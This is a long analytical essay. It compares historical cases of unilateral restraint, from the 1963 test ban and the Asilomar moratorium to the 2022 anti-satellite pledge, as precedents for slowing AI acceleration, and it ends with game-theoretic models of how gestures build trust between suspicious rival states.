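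Until 1993 the United States kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff ready to resume atmospheric testing, at a total cost of $1.6 billion to $3 billion. It never used them for that purpose, but if the Soviets had broken the treaty, it could have resumed testing without years of rebuilding.

Each government could detect the other's atmospheric tests without inspectors. A nuclear explosion in the open air produces a pressure wave, an electromagnetic pulse and a drifting cloud of radioactive debris, all of which distant instruments can pick up. Scientists from both sides studied these methods together in Geneva in 1958 and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton, a fraction of the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Even without that network, American analysts used acoustic sensors to identify the first Soviet test of September 1961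 almost as soon as it happened, and they had a rough estimate of its size before data arrived from any of their other instruments.

An underground test hides most of the evidence that other tests leave, so monitors have to rely on the tremor. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, calculated that a tester could make even the tremor much weaker by setting off the bomb inside a very large cavity. A ten-kiloton bomb would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres, and several of Eisenhower's advisers thought nobody would dig one. But the theory survived scrutiny and gave opponents of a complete ban a lasting argument. The treaty therefore covered only the tests that each side could see, which left out those underground.

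### What stopped and what moved underground

The counts in the table come from Burr and Montford and from Cortright's *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban* (2025). The 1962 figure is Burr and Montford's two-year total minus Cortright's total for 1961.

| Period | Countries | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–58 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | 231 in the atmosphere, about 38 a year |
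| 1961 | Soviet Union | 59 |
| 1961 | United States | 10, all underground |
| 1962 | United States and Soviet Union | more than 130 |
| After the treaty | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | none in the atmosphere |
| Mid-1960s to mid-1970s | France | 50 in the atmosphere |
| 1964–80 | China | 23 in the atmosphere |

The treaty was a clear success for public health. The three countries that signed it in Moscow had carried out nearly all atmospheric nuclear tests, and they stopped. American government researchers tentatively concluded in 2001 that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States, so continued testing at the 1962 rate would have done serious harm. France and China stayed outside the treaty and kept adding to the fallout, but on a much smaller scale.

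The treaty did little to slow the development of weapons. In August 1963, the month of the signing, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built American nuclear weapons, began to prepare more powerful underground tests. By 1968 the United States was testing underground in the megaton range. The New York Review of Books (1970) argued that the total volume of testing had grown since the treaty, and that engineers had learned to do underground almost everything they had once done in the air. That included work on missiles with several separately aimed warheads and on defences against missiles. The claim about volume depends on the starting year, because 1961 and 1962 were exceptional. Burr and Montford agree, however, that the treaty contributed to the arms race by making underground tests routine.

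American officials had promised as much to win votes. McNamara told the Senate that the treaty would slow Soviet progress and so prolong American technological superiority. He was blunter with a West German audience, predicting that it would leave the United States with nuclear technology that the Soviets could never obtain. These arguments helped win over sceptics at home, but they gave any Soviet official who heard them good reason to wonder whether Kennedy's restraint had been a concession.

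The treaty allows underground tests only if no radioactive debris leaves the testing country's territory, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains. Some American and Soviet underground tests nevertheless released gases and particles that crossed borders. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that the two governments avoided criticizing each other publicly over these possible breaches. Both wanted to keep the treaty and both were open to the same complaint, so the leaks did not cause a crisis.

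### Etzioni's experiment and the other explanations

Amitai Etzioni, the sociologist who had proposed gradualism in 1962, made the best-known case that the speech set off reciprocal moves. His article "The Kennedy Experiment" treated the events of 1963 as a test of his theory. One side made a series of limited, mainly psychological gestures, the other returned them, and tension fell before either had given up anything of great military value. Etzioni thought the process stalled that autumn because it was working too well. Soviet leaders had begun to offer initiatives that Washington would have had to answer. West Germany was objecting, a presidential election was a year away, and the administration feared losing control.

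Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy specialist at Harvard, takes a similar view in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) and adds that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Kennedy could have read the book without mentioning it to Bundy. If he planned no further steps, though, the summer of 1963 shows at most what one well-chosen step can do when the rival already has reasons to respond, not how well Osgood's full programme works.

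Khrushchev had several reasons to accept a limited treaty. The Cuban crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments and made them more interested in a test ban. The crisis explains why he wrote to Kennedy in December, but the talks in January failed, and by March his position had hardened. Something else must have changed his mind about a limited treaty between March and July.

The quarrel with China fits the timing of Khrushchev's offer better. He made it in East Berlin on 2 July, three days before Soviet and Chinese leaders were due to begin talks in Moscow. China was developing a bomb and opposed any test ban. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate Beijing by leaving it almost alone in refusing a popular treaty. Gromyko's wife also told the American ambassador at a reception that the treaty would let Moscow call China to account when it held its first test. Khrushchev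 therefore had a strong reason to choose the West that summer, whatever Kennedy had promised, though this doesn't prove that he would have ignored Kennedy's speech if the Chinese had been friendlier.

Khrushchev also had economic motives. On 30 July, the CIA told the Joint Chiefs that his likely motives included the prospect of Soviet defence cuts. Roger Hilsman, an official in Kennedy's State Department, thought the strain on Soviet resources had led Khrushchev first to put missiles in Cuba and then to agree to the treaty.

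Public fear of fallout does less to explain the treaty's timing. It had been strong since 1954, when an American test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and it had not prevented the enormous test series of 1961 and 1962. But it helps explain why the governments chose to ban tests in the atmosphere, and why so many senators voted in favour. According to the New York Review of Books, the public campaign lost its force once the fallout stopped. Parents who had worried about radioactive strontium in milk were less alarmed by explosions under the Nevada desert.

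Neither side had moved far enough on inspections to allow a complete ban, so they could agree only on a treaty that didn't need them. Kennedy's pledge had hinted at such a treaty, since it covered only tests that the Soviet Union could detect without inspections. He may not have intended the hint, because he still hoped for a complete ban and instructed Harriman to try for one.

A harsher criticism is that the United States gave little in return. In late July Khrushchev proposed a freeze or cut in military budgets, troop reductions in Germany, and observers at airfields and railway junctions to guard against surprise attack. The New York Review of Books argued that the West took the treaty and gave him nothing, and that this humiliation contributed to his fall the following year. The link to his fall is conjecture, but Khrushchev did abandon his demand for a complete ban, accept a form of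 testing in which he thought he was at a disadvantage, and fail to get the non-aggression pact. Kennedy's advisers also had mixed motives for the speech. Cousins had suggested that a peaceful tone would make Soviet attacks on American policy sound hollow, and Kennedy valued the suggestion.

The speech probably helped Khrushchev do something that already suited him. It gave him an American gesture to respond to, so he did not seem to be retreating, and it improved relations just before negotiators met. Burr and Montford likewise credit both the speech and the secret correspondence with breaking the deadlock. There is much less reason to think the pledge would have produced a treaty if the Soviet Union had not been quarrelling with China, or if the draft had required inspectors.

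### The production cuts of 1964

Bunn thinks Etzioni ended the story too early, because reciprocal initiatives continued under Lyndon Johnson, who became president after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963. The most important came in 1964, when the United States and the Soviet Union each cut production of fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium used in nuclear weapons) without a treaty. Bunn also counts cuts to defence budgets and to the forces facing each other in central Europe, so the later initiatives covered several fields, as Osgood had recommended.

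The production cuts came closer than the test ban to limiting the arsenals, since a country with less fissile material can build fewer bombs. They were also much harder to verify. Other countries could detect an atmospheric test from a distance, but a reactor or enrichment plant could change its output without any sign as obvious. Khrushchev had refused to let in inspectors even to investigate tremors that might have been underground tests. Each side therefore had to rely more on trust than it had the year before.

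The two cuts in fissile material production fit the pattern expected of graduated reciprocation, but a government that already has plenty of the material may want to make less anyway. The cuts are good evidence that rivals can coordinate restraint without signing anything, but weaker evidence that either made a sacrifice because the other had.

### A danger that Kennedy did not have to disclose

Kennedy told Khrushchev nothing new about nuclear weapons. He said in his speech that a single bomb could carry almost ten times the explosive force that all the Allied air forces delivered in the Second World War, and that a total war would destroy both countries within a day. Khrushchev had his own bombs and had been through the Cuban missile crisis, so he could not doubt this danger even if he doubted Kennedy's intentions.

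A government that warned a rival about AI acceleration would have to prove both the danger and its own good faith, and the warning might prompt the rival to speed up. Kennedy did not have to prove the danger or risk speeding up the Soviet program, and nothing he said in June helped Soviet scientists build a better weapon. The events of 1963 are therefore evidence about restraint and an invitation when both sides already agree on the threat. They cannot show whether restraint would convince a rival of a threat it had not yet seen for itself.

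## Other self-imposed limits: matched, ignored and exploited

Kennedy's test pledge was one of several limits on research or weapons that governments and groups of scientists announced between 1939 and 2022, hoping others would do the same. Some initiators found partners within days, while others waited years. One rival signed a treaty and then secretly expanded the programme it had promised to end. Unlike Kennedy, two groups of scientists also had to warn of a new danger.

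### Szilard's attempt to stop publication on fission

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee there, saw that if each split released at least two more neutrons, these could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. He had worried about chain reactions since 1933, and in 1935 had proposed that nuclear physicists in a few countries share sensitive results only among themselves. Leading British physicists found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

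On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was one of the few that could look for the extra neutrons. Their correspondence shows that this first warning was tentative. Szilard mentioned bombs that would be "extremely dangerous", particularly in the hands of certain governments, but he called the letter "merely a precaution" and promised to cable if American physicists decided to hold back their results. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered "Nuts!" to his plea for secrecy, so Szilard had no restraint to offer yet.

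The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), found that Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie two days after Szilard did, and described his own work on fission but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published the news that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists made the same discovery that month, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a definite offer, saying that the Americans were holding back their results and asking whether Joliot-Curie would do the same. Under the proposal, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who came first, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange results privately. Two prominent British physicists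 promised support, and a competing group in Washington agreed to cooperate.

The French refused within a week. In their first cable they called the proposal very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported related work in Washington. Szilard explained that this work concerned a different and harmless effect. Joliot-Curie replied that he favored publishing now.

Joliot-Curie and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away and nuclear power much closer. They needed to be first with their discoveries to raise money for reactors. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact whose only backers, as far as they knew, were two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or Niels Bohr had written to them. Joliot-Curie accepted Szilard's warning but rejected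 the offer. In a letter of 19 April, he told Szilard that he had been among the first to understand Szilard's reasons and agreed with the principle, but that an agreement had to cover every laboratory likely to take up the question.

The American restraint was also nearly invisible from Paris, because a missing paper looks the same whether its author is withholding it or has not finished it. Szilard wanted to keep withholding results even if the French published. He reasoned that the Americans would then know the French results while the French would not know theirs, and that Joliot-Curie would have to agree to withhold his results too. Szilard's restraint therefore gave up publicity but no knowledge, and a suspicious physicist in Paris could have seen it as a way for the physicists in New York to get ahead.

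On 22 April, despite Szilard's warning, the French published the result he most feared, an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed.

A year later, as German troops were overrunning France, a secrecy plan that needed no foreign partner succeeded. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which held back the sensitive ones. He expected to publish them eventually with their original dates so that their authors would not lose credit. Columbia had already persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists got the same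 measurement wrong and turned to deuterium, which was so rare that they never had enough. *New report* (2015), from MIRI, an American institute that studies risks from AI, concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, though this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

### The Berg letter on recombinant DNA

According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, scientists attempted nothing comparable again until 1974, when a group of American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. A scientist cuts the DNA with an enzyme and splices in a foreign gene, and a bacterium copies the result as it multiplies. The usual bacterium was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut.

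Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, limited his own work before asking other scientists to limit theirs. In 1971 he was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned him to object. Berg consulted other scientists and that autumn postponed the part of the experiment that worried them (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

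In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, told a conference how one enzyme had let him join DNA from different sources. The participants voted to write to the US National Academy of Sciences, and *Science* printed their letter, the first public warning about such research, in September. They wrote that some hybrid molecules might be hazardous and asked for a committee to study them, but did not ask anyone to stop. The work continued, and by the following summer researchers had put toad genes into *E. coli* and spliced fruit-fly DNA into molecules that could multiply there.

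The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee, which met on 17 April 1974. Berg remembered one member, Norton Zinder, saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. That July, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) called on scientists throughout the world to "join with the members of this committee" in deferring two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

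The letter combined a warning, restraint and an invitation in about a page. Its authors admitted that nobody had demonstrated the potential risk that worried them, and that worthwhile experiments would suffer. They stopped their own work without waiting for others to agree. They said the halt could end once scientists had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them, and they proposed an international meeting early the next year to discuss both. They wanted everyone to defer the same experiments, whereas Osgood's initiator leaves others to choose their reply.

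The letter's eleven signatories included Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen, who had done much to create the technique and could expect to lose most from a delay. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that the two decided together to sign, although they had no part in planning the meeting that followed. The halt covered only the experiments the signatories thought most dangerous, so they could still pursue much of what interested them. Three of them, for example, had unpublished results with fruit-fly DNA, and the letter asked scientists only to weigh such experiments carefully.

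Some Europeans suspected a trick. Charles Weissmann, who directed a molecular biology institute in Zurich, recalled a colleague saying that the Americans were setting up a "closed shop". According to the colleague, they had obtained the first interesting results and would probably continue exploring them while their moratorium kept everyone else out. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes a wider fear among European scientists of falling further behind the United States. A Chinese official might well react the same way to an American offer to limit AI.

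Yet the Europeans joined the halt. Berg's colleagues had described the letter at meetings in Belgium and New York in May and June, so leading European biologists were not surprised by it. On 19 July, the day after Berg's committee announced its proposals to the press, the head of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) wrote to Berg offering support. Britain set up its own expert committee on 27 July. Berg then gave the Europeans a say in what would replace the halt. He wrote that he "desperately" needed them on the organising committee for the international meeting, and the Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner accepted. In December European governments agreed to help pay for their scientists to attend.

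Self-interest helped too. EMBO's scientists saw a chance to get a high-security laboratory in Heidelberg and to influence the American rules so that they would not disadvantage European researchers. The Europeans of 1974 had received their offer from a national academy and could help decide what happened next, whereas Joliot-Curie's had come from two refugees and he had no role in drafting it.

*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) states that the moratorium was "universally observed", despite widespread consternation among scientists. Berg and Singer were hardly neutral, since they had helped to organise it, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* uses the same words. Nobody inspected laboratories, so the claim can only mean that no violation came to light.

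Biologists had good reasons to comply. They earned their reputations by publishing, and other scientists would recognise a forbidden experiment as soon as it appeared in print. Many also relied on a few public funders, including the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which gave grants to European as well as American laboratories. A government developing AI for military use does not need to publish, because it can benefit from a result that nobody else knows about.

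The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 150 scientists came, roughly 60 of them from outside the United States. They did not all agree, but they decided that the research should resume under strict guidelines after a seven-month halt. The NIH issued detailed rules in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence accumulated, until most recombinant DNA experiments needed no special regulation.

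The warning's effects outlasted the halt. American legislators drafted bills to control the research, towns held hearings, and opponents asked the courts to ban it. By 1977 Berg had hardly any time left for experiments, according to the magazine Distillations. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Berg and Singer think that the scientists' candour served them well in the long run, since Congress passed no restrictive national law. They also report that researchers had by then done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. If the danger was never real, the world lost seven months of a few types of experiment, which is a small loss for a mistake of that kind. A government that warns of AI acceleration might likewise face demands from its own public for far more restraint than it had planned.

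### Biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons. The United States would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, whatever other countries did. Three months later he extended the renunciation to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. His advisers had concluded that biological weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear weapons, and that cheap ones would mainly help poorer countries threaten the United States.

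The Soviet Union at first insisted on a treaty that also covered chemical weapons, but in March 1971 it accepted one on biological weapons alone. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, less than two and a half years after Nixon's announcement. From what diplomats could see at the time, the Soviet Union had reciprocated Nixon's restraint, which had helped produce a treaty banning an entire class of weapons.

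The convention had no system of inspection. The Soviet government signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that set out to apply the new genetics to weapons. This was in the same years as the Berg letter, so "universally observed" may not be true of Soviet military laboratories. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

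American compliance was also hard to verify. The United States opened former weapons facilities to other uses, but making vaccines requires much of the same equipment and many of the same skills as making weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had believed the American renunciation was a fraud. The restraint was real, but it did not reassure them, and some worked on weapons believing they were keeping up. AI research poses the same problem, since a company can use the same cluster of computers to serve customers and to train a more powerful model.

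### Two halts in nuclear testing

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year from the opening of test-ban talks on 31 October, provided that the Soviet Union also stopped. The Soviet Union tested two more bombs in the first days of November, and then both sides observed the moratorium. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but it still held off.

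Only habit and the risk of blame then kept either side from testing. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded the first bomb two days later. It carried out many tests that year, all within about three months. A series that large takes a long time to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have begun while their government was still observing the halt. The United States began small underground tests within two weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until the following April.

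American monitors could detect the explosions but had no comparable way to detect the preparations. In a 2024 commentary for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, arms-control specialist Simon Cleobury argues that this is a general problem with moratoria. Anyone would notice a nuclear test, he says, but a state could secretly build up its ability to test and then revoke its promise. The 1961 resumption helps explain why Kennedy refused another indefinite moratorium, and why his military chiefs later insisted on being ready to resume. With AI, a rival could keep to a limit on large training runs while gathering chips and data to use once the limit ended.

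The Soviet Union went first in 1985, when its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, halted nuclear tests and invited the United States to join. The halt began on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Gorbachev had promised it only until the end of the year, but he extended it several times while American tests continued. Osgood recommended this kind of patience. The Reagan administration still refused to join, because it wanted to develop new weapons and argued that a country relying on nuclear deterrence had to test. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after a year and a half without tests.

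Gorbachev had more influence on the American public and Congress. Cortright, who led one of the campaigns, recalls that a petition for a joint halt gained more than a million signatures in three months. In 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to stop funding tests above one kiloton, but the Senate did not agree. The House passed similar measures in the next two years, and the Senate blocked them again.

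Congress imposed a nine-month halt to nuclear testing in 1992. President George H. W. Bush opposed it, but he signed it because supporters had attached it to a spending bill that included money for his home state of Texas. Bill Clinton later extended it. Cortright traces the halt to the campaign that Gorbachev's announcement had strengthened. The connection is plausible, but the Cold War had ended by then, which removed much of the case for new weapons. Gorbachev had also announced a second halt in October 1991, which Russia continued. Even if the first moratorium contributed something, the American halt came seven years after it, and an initiator in a fast-moving AI race could not wait that long.

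### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

The fastest exchange between the two superpowers began on 27 September 1991. Bush announced that the United States would bring home most of its short-range nuclear weapons and destroy many of them, remove nuclear weapons from its surface ships, and take its bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Gorbachev answered on 5 October with comparable steps, including the new halt in testing.

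Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, calls these the fastest nuclear arms reductions ever and presents them as an example of Osgood's method. Bidgood also interprets Bush's approach as graduated reciprocation. Bush acted in line with several of Osgood's rules when he announced definite steps, did not wait for an agreement, and accepted a reply similar but not identical to his own measures. But he began with a very large step, whereas Osgood advised starting small.

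Bush could make these cuts at little risk because Soviet armies were leaving eastern Europe, and short-range weapons in Germany had lost most of their purpose. After the failed coup against Gorbachev in August, American officials were more afraid that the Soviet government would lose control of its weapons than that it would use them. Gorbachev also feared losing control of them, and he had very little money. The two sides had not agreed on inspections, and outsiders later had trouble establishing how many short-range weapons Russia had destroyed.

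In the same year, the Bush administration announced an aggressive programme of underground nuclear tests. It willingly gave up weapons it no longer needed but resisted a limit on developing new ones. This precedent is discouraging for an initiator that wants to slow AI acceleration, because the initiator would be asking its rival to limit the development of new systems.

### The pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests

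In April 2022 the United States promised to conduct no more tests in which a missile launched from the ground, sea or air destroys a satellite. Such a test leaves thousands of fragments in orbit, where they can damage anyone's spacecraft. China had conducted one in 2007, the United States in 2008, India in 2019 and Russia in November 2021.

The United States gave up little by making this promise. It had already shown that it could destroy a satellite, and it could still build interceptors and practise against targets that leave no lasting debris. It also had more satellites to protect than any other country. Other countries can easily check whether it keeps the promise, because radars track the debris from a destroyed satellite. As with nuclear testing, preparations for a future test would be much harder to detect.

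Canada made the same pledge within a month, and by the end of 2023 nearly 40 countries had done so, including every member of the European Union. Bunn's figure of "scores" in June 2023 better fits the wider diplomatic support shown in December 2022, when 155 states voted for a United Nations resolution urging countries not to conduct these tests. Russia and China voted against it and had not joined the pledge when Bunn wrote. India, the only other country to have destroyed a satellite in this way, abstained. Almost all the countries that accepted the invitation were therefore giving up tests they had never conducted.

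Cleobury argues that no country opposes the pledge in principle, and that some refuse only because they do not want to support an American initiative. Russia and China have their own proposals for preventing an arms race in space, and joining the pledge would have helped the United States set the agenda. China has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first, which Cleobury counts as a form of moratorium, but the United States has not matched that promise. China and the United States could each match the other's promise without much sacrifice, but neither has persuaded the other to do so.

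### The seven cases compared

| Case | What the initiator gave up | What others could see | Response | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | Early publication, though not the research | Very little | Joliot-Curie refused | Under a week |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | All nuclear tests | Explosions, but few preparations | The Soviet Union matched it, then resumed with a large series | Days to match; almost three years to resumption |
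| Biological weapons, 1969 | Weapons of little military use to it | Very little inside laboratories | The Soviet Union signed a treaty and secretly broke it | Under two and a half years to the treaty; 23 years to the Russian admission |
| Berg letter, 1974 | Two types of experiment | Whatever scientists published | Scientists abroad joined | Days to weeks |
| Gorbachev's test halt, 1985–87 | All nuclear tests | Explosions large enough to detect | Washington refused; Congress imposed a halt later | Seven years to the American halt |
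| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Mostly weapons it no longer needed | Some withdrawals, but not total stocks | The Soviet Union made comparable cuts | Eight days to the announcement |
| Anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Tests that leave debris | Any destructive test | Allies joined; Russia and China did not | One month for the first ally |

The seven cases were chosen for what they can teach, so they cannot show how often such initiatives succeed. They also leave out initiatives that failed so quietly that historians took little interest in them. Comparing the seven can still suggest what to look for in a new offer.

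Being able to check the other side's conduct protected the initiator more than it persuaded the rival. Washington learned almost at once that the Soviets had resumed nuclear testing in 1961 and could respond, whereas the Soviet biological weapons programme grew secretly for years despite a treaty. Other governments could verify Gorbachev's testing halt fairly well and the anti-satellite pledge very well, but the rivals that mattered most declined to join. In 1991 neither side could properly verify the other's cuts, yet both went ahead because each wanted to be rid of the weapons.

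Most of the initiators gave up something they did not greatly need, so these cases are weak evidence of how a rival would respond to a real sacrifice. Gorbachev's first halt to nuclear testing was probably the largest sacrifice among the state initiatives, and the United States did not match it while it lasted. The Reagan administration wanted to test for reasons that no Soviet concession was likely to change, so its refusal doesn't show that such sacrifices fail. It does suggest that an initiator should find out what the rival wants before deciding how much to give up.

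How a halt ends also matters. Berg and his colleagues set conditions and proposed a meeting, so scientists could resume without accusing one another of bad faith. The 1958 moratorium had no such procedure. It continued after its first year until the side that had prepared in secret chose to end it. Gorbachev kept setting new dates, which let him extend his offer without committing himself indefinitely, but he still had to resume testing without a response from Washington.

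The closest precedents for a warning about AI acceleration are Szilard's and Berg's. Both men warned of a danger that nobody had yet demonstrated and asked people to give up work that might make their names. Joliot-Curie believed that other laboratories would publish if he did not. The Europeans of 1974 had similar fears about the Americans, but they saw eminent scientists stop first and then helped write the rules. The Europeans and Americans were also colleagues who met often and read the same journals, and they were not preparing for war with each other. Berg's approach has never been tested between rivals who were. None of the five government initiatives began by telling a rival about a danger it did not already know about.

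## What restraint tells a suspicious rival

An initiator that limits its own AI work wants its rival to conclude that it believes its own warning and that it will not exploit its lead. The rival can accept either conclusion and reject the other. A government may fear what its laboratories are building and still hope to use it to dominate rivals. Another may have no wish to dominate anyone but exaggerate a danger because it wants the race to slow down.

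A short halt to AI-run research makes the warning more credible, but it is poor evidence of peaceful intentions, since a hostile government that feared losing control of its models would also stop until it had fixed them. A ban on some military uses of AI is better evidence of peaceful intentions but does less to support the warning, because a government could adopt one without believing that AI was speeding up at all.

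| Restraint | Evidence that the initiator believes its warning | Evidence that it will not exploit its lead |
|---|---|---|
| A short halt to AI-run research | Good, if the halt sets back work it values | Weak, because it may resume once its models are safe |
| A slowdown long enough for the rival to catch up part of the way | Good | Good, because a government bent on dominance needs the lead |
| A limit on military uses of AI | Weak | Moderate, if the rival can check it |

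Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, describes a general form of this problem. A state often cannot tell which issue motivated another state's cooperative act, so it doesn't know how much the act reveals about the issues that matter most to it. Hostile governments can exploit this by presenting a concession on a minor matter as proof of general goodwill. An initiator that halted research purely for its own safety could likewise present the halt as a favour to its rival.

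### How far a gesture should change a rival's mind

Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, worked out the best-known theory of how states reassure each other. According to Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, two trustworthy states can manage it if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. A gesture is then informative because a hostile government would be less likely to make it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how informative:

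new trust = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Here p is the rival's prior trust, the probability it assigned to the initiator being benign before it saw the gesture. q is the probability that a hostile initiator would make the same gesture. The formula assumes that a benign initiator would certainly make it.

Suppose the rival's initial trust, p, is 0.3. If a hostile initiator is as certain to make the gesture as a benign one, q is 1 and trust stays at 0.30. If a hostile initiator would make it half the time, trust rises to 0.46, and if only one time in ten, to 0.81. If the rival is already certain that the initiator is hostile, p is zero and stays at zero whatever the initiator does.

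The rival has to make this calculation separately for each conclusion. Suppose its confidence in both starts at 0.3, and it thinks a government that believed its own warning would certainly halt research, while one that did not would halt only one time in ten. A halt then raises its confidence in the warning to 0.81. But if it thinks a frightened government would halt as readily whether it was hostile or benign, its confidence in the initiator's intentions stays at 0.3.

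How much trust is enough depends on what each side stands to gain and lose. Yoder and Haynes (2020) present a simple version of Kydd's model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or compete, and neither knows whether the other is benign or hostile. A benign player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other, 0 if both compete and −1 if the other exploits it. A hostile player prefers exploiting the other to mutual cooperation, so its top two payoffs are swapped.

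If there were only one round, a hostile player would always compete, so a benign player should cooperate only if its trust, the probability it assigns to the other being benign, is at least 0.5. A gesture that raised trust from 0.3 to 0.46 would fall just short. To raise it from 0.3 to 0.5, the initiator needs a gesture that a hostile government would make less than about 43% of the time.

Kydd adds an earlier round in which the players can earn that trust. Its payoffs are those of the final round multiplied by α, the size of the first-round stakes. A hostile player who cooperates in the first round to win trust gives up α, whatever the other player does. It can expect to gain 2p in the final round, because with probability p the other player is benign and will cooperate. The deception therefore loses more than it gains once α is above 2p. A benign player worries that a hostile partner will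 exploit it in the first round, and it will refuse to cooperate if α is above 2p/(1 − 2p).

With p = 0.3 on both sides, these limits are 0.6 and 1.5. Between them, benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile ones do not, so cooperation proves good intentions. Kydd stresses that such a range exists however little the players trust each other, and that less trust calls for smaller stakes. But the range also narrows as trust falls. With p = 0.1, it runs only from 0.2 to 0.25, and an initiator that did not know exactly how suspicious its rival was would have trouble choosing stakes within it.

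Kydd's lower limit qualifies Osgood's advice to begin with small steps. If a step is so small that a hostile government would also take it, the rival learns nothing from it.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for real money. The computer assigned each player a type and told each the chance that the other was benign. The results supported Kydd's main idea. Benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals when first-round stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest. In the final round, pairs of benign players cooperated most often when the first-round stakes had been intermediate, as Kydd predicted.

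The players still cooperated much less often than the model predicts. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, 60 to 80% of the benign pairs ended in conflict even at intermediate stakes. Prior trust mattered a good deal, which contradicts Kydd's claim that suspicious players need only start with smaller stakes. The players knew their payoffs and the odds exactly, and they could see at once what the other had done. Governments know much less, so the model probably overstates an initiator's chances of securing cooperation.

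### The trouble with gestures that are easy to undo

An initiator has good reason to choose a limit that it can lift quickly, because it can then resume work without much harm if the rival does nothing. But a hostile initiator could accept the same limit for the same reason, which pushes q towards 1.

A limit that requires more sacrifice lowers q, but benign governments may not accept it either. Suppose such a limit cuts q from 0.5 to 0.1, and a benign initiator would accept it only half the time. If the rival's trust starts at 0.3, it rises to 0.68 when the initiator accepts the limit, compared with 0.81 if every benign initiator would accept. If the initiator considers the limit and declines, the rival's trust drops to 0.19, even though half of benign governments would also have declined.

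Yoder argues that honest governments usually have to give something up to reassure a rival, but not to threaten one. A government that truly means to fight can stake its reputation on a threat without expecting to lose it, since it never expects to back down. A peaceful government that gives up military strength becomes more vulnerable to every state, including those that had no part in the exchange. If the United States slowed its AI work to reassure China, it would also slow down relative to Russia.

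The initiator can escape part of this conflict because a limit that is easy to lift may still require sacrifice while it lasts. A government that halts its largest training runs for six months can resume whenever it likes, but it cannot recover the months that have passed. The evidence of good intentions therefore builds up slowly, and the initiator can lift the limit whenever the rival's conduct gives it reason to.

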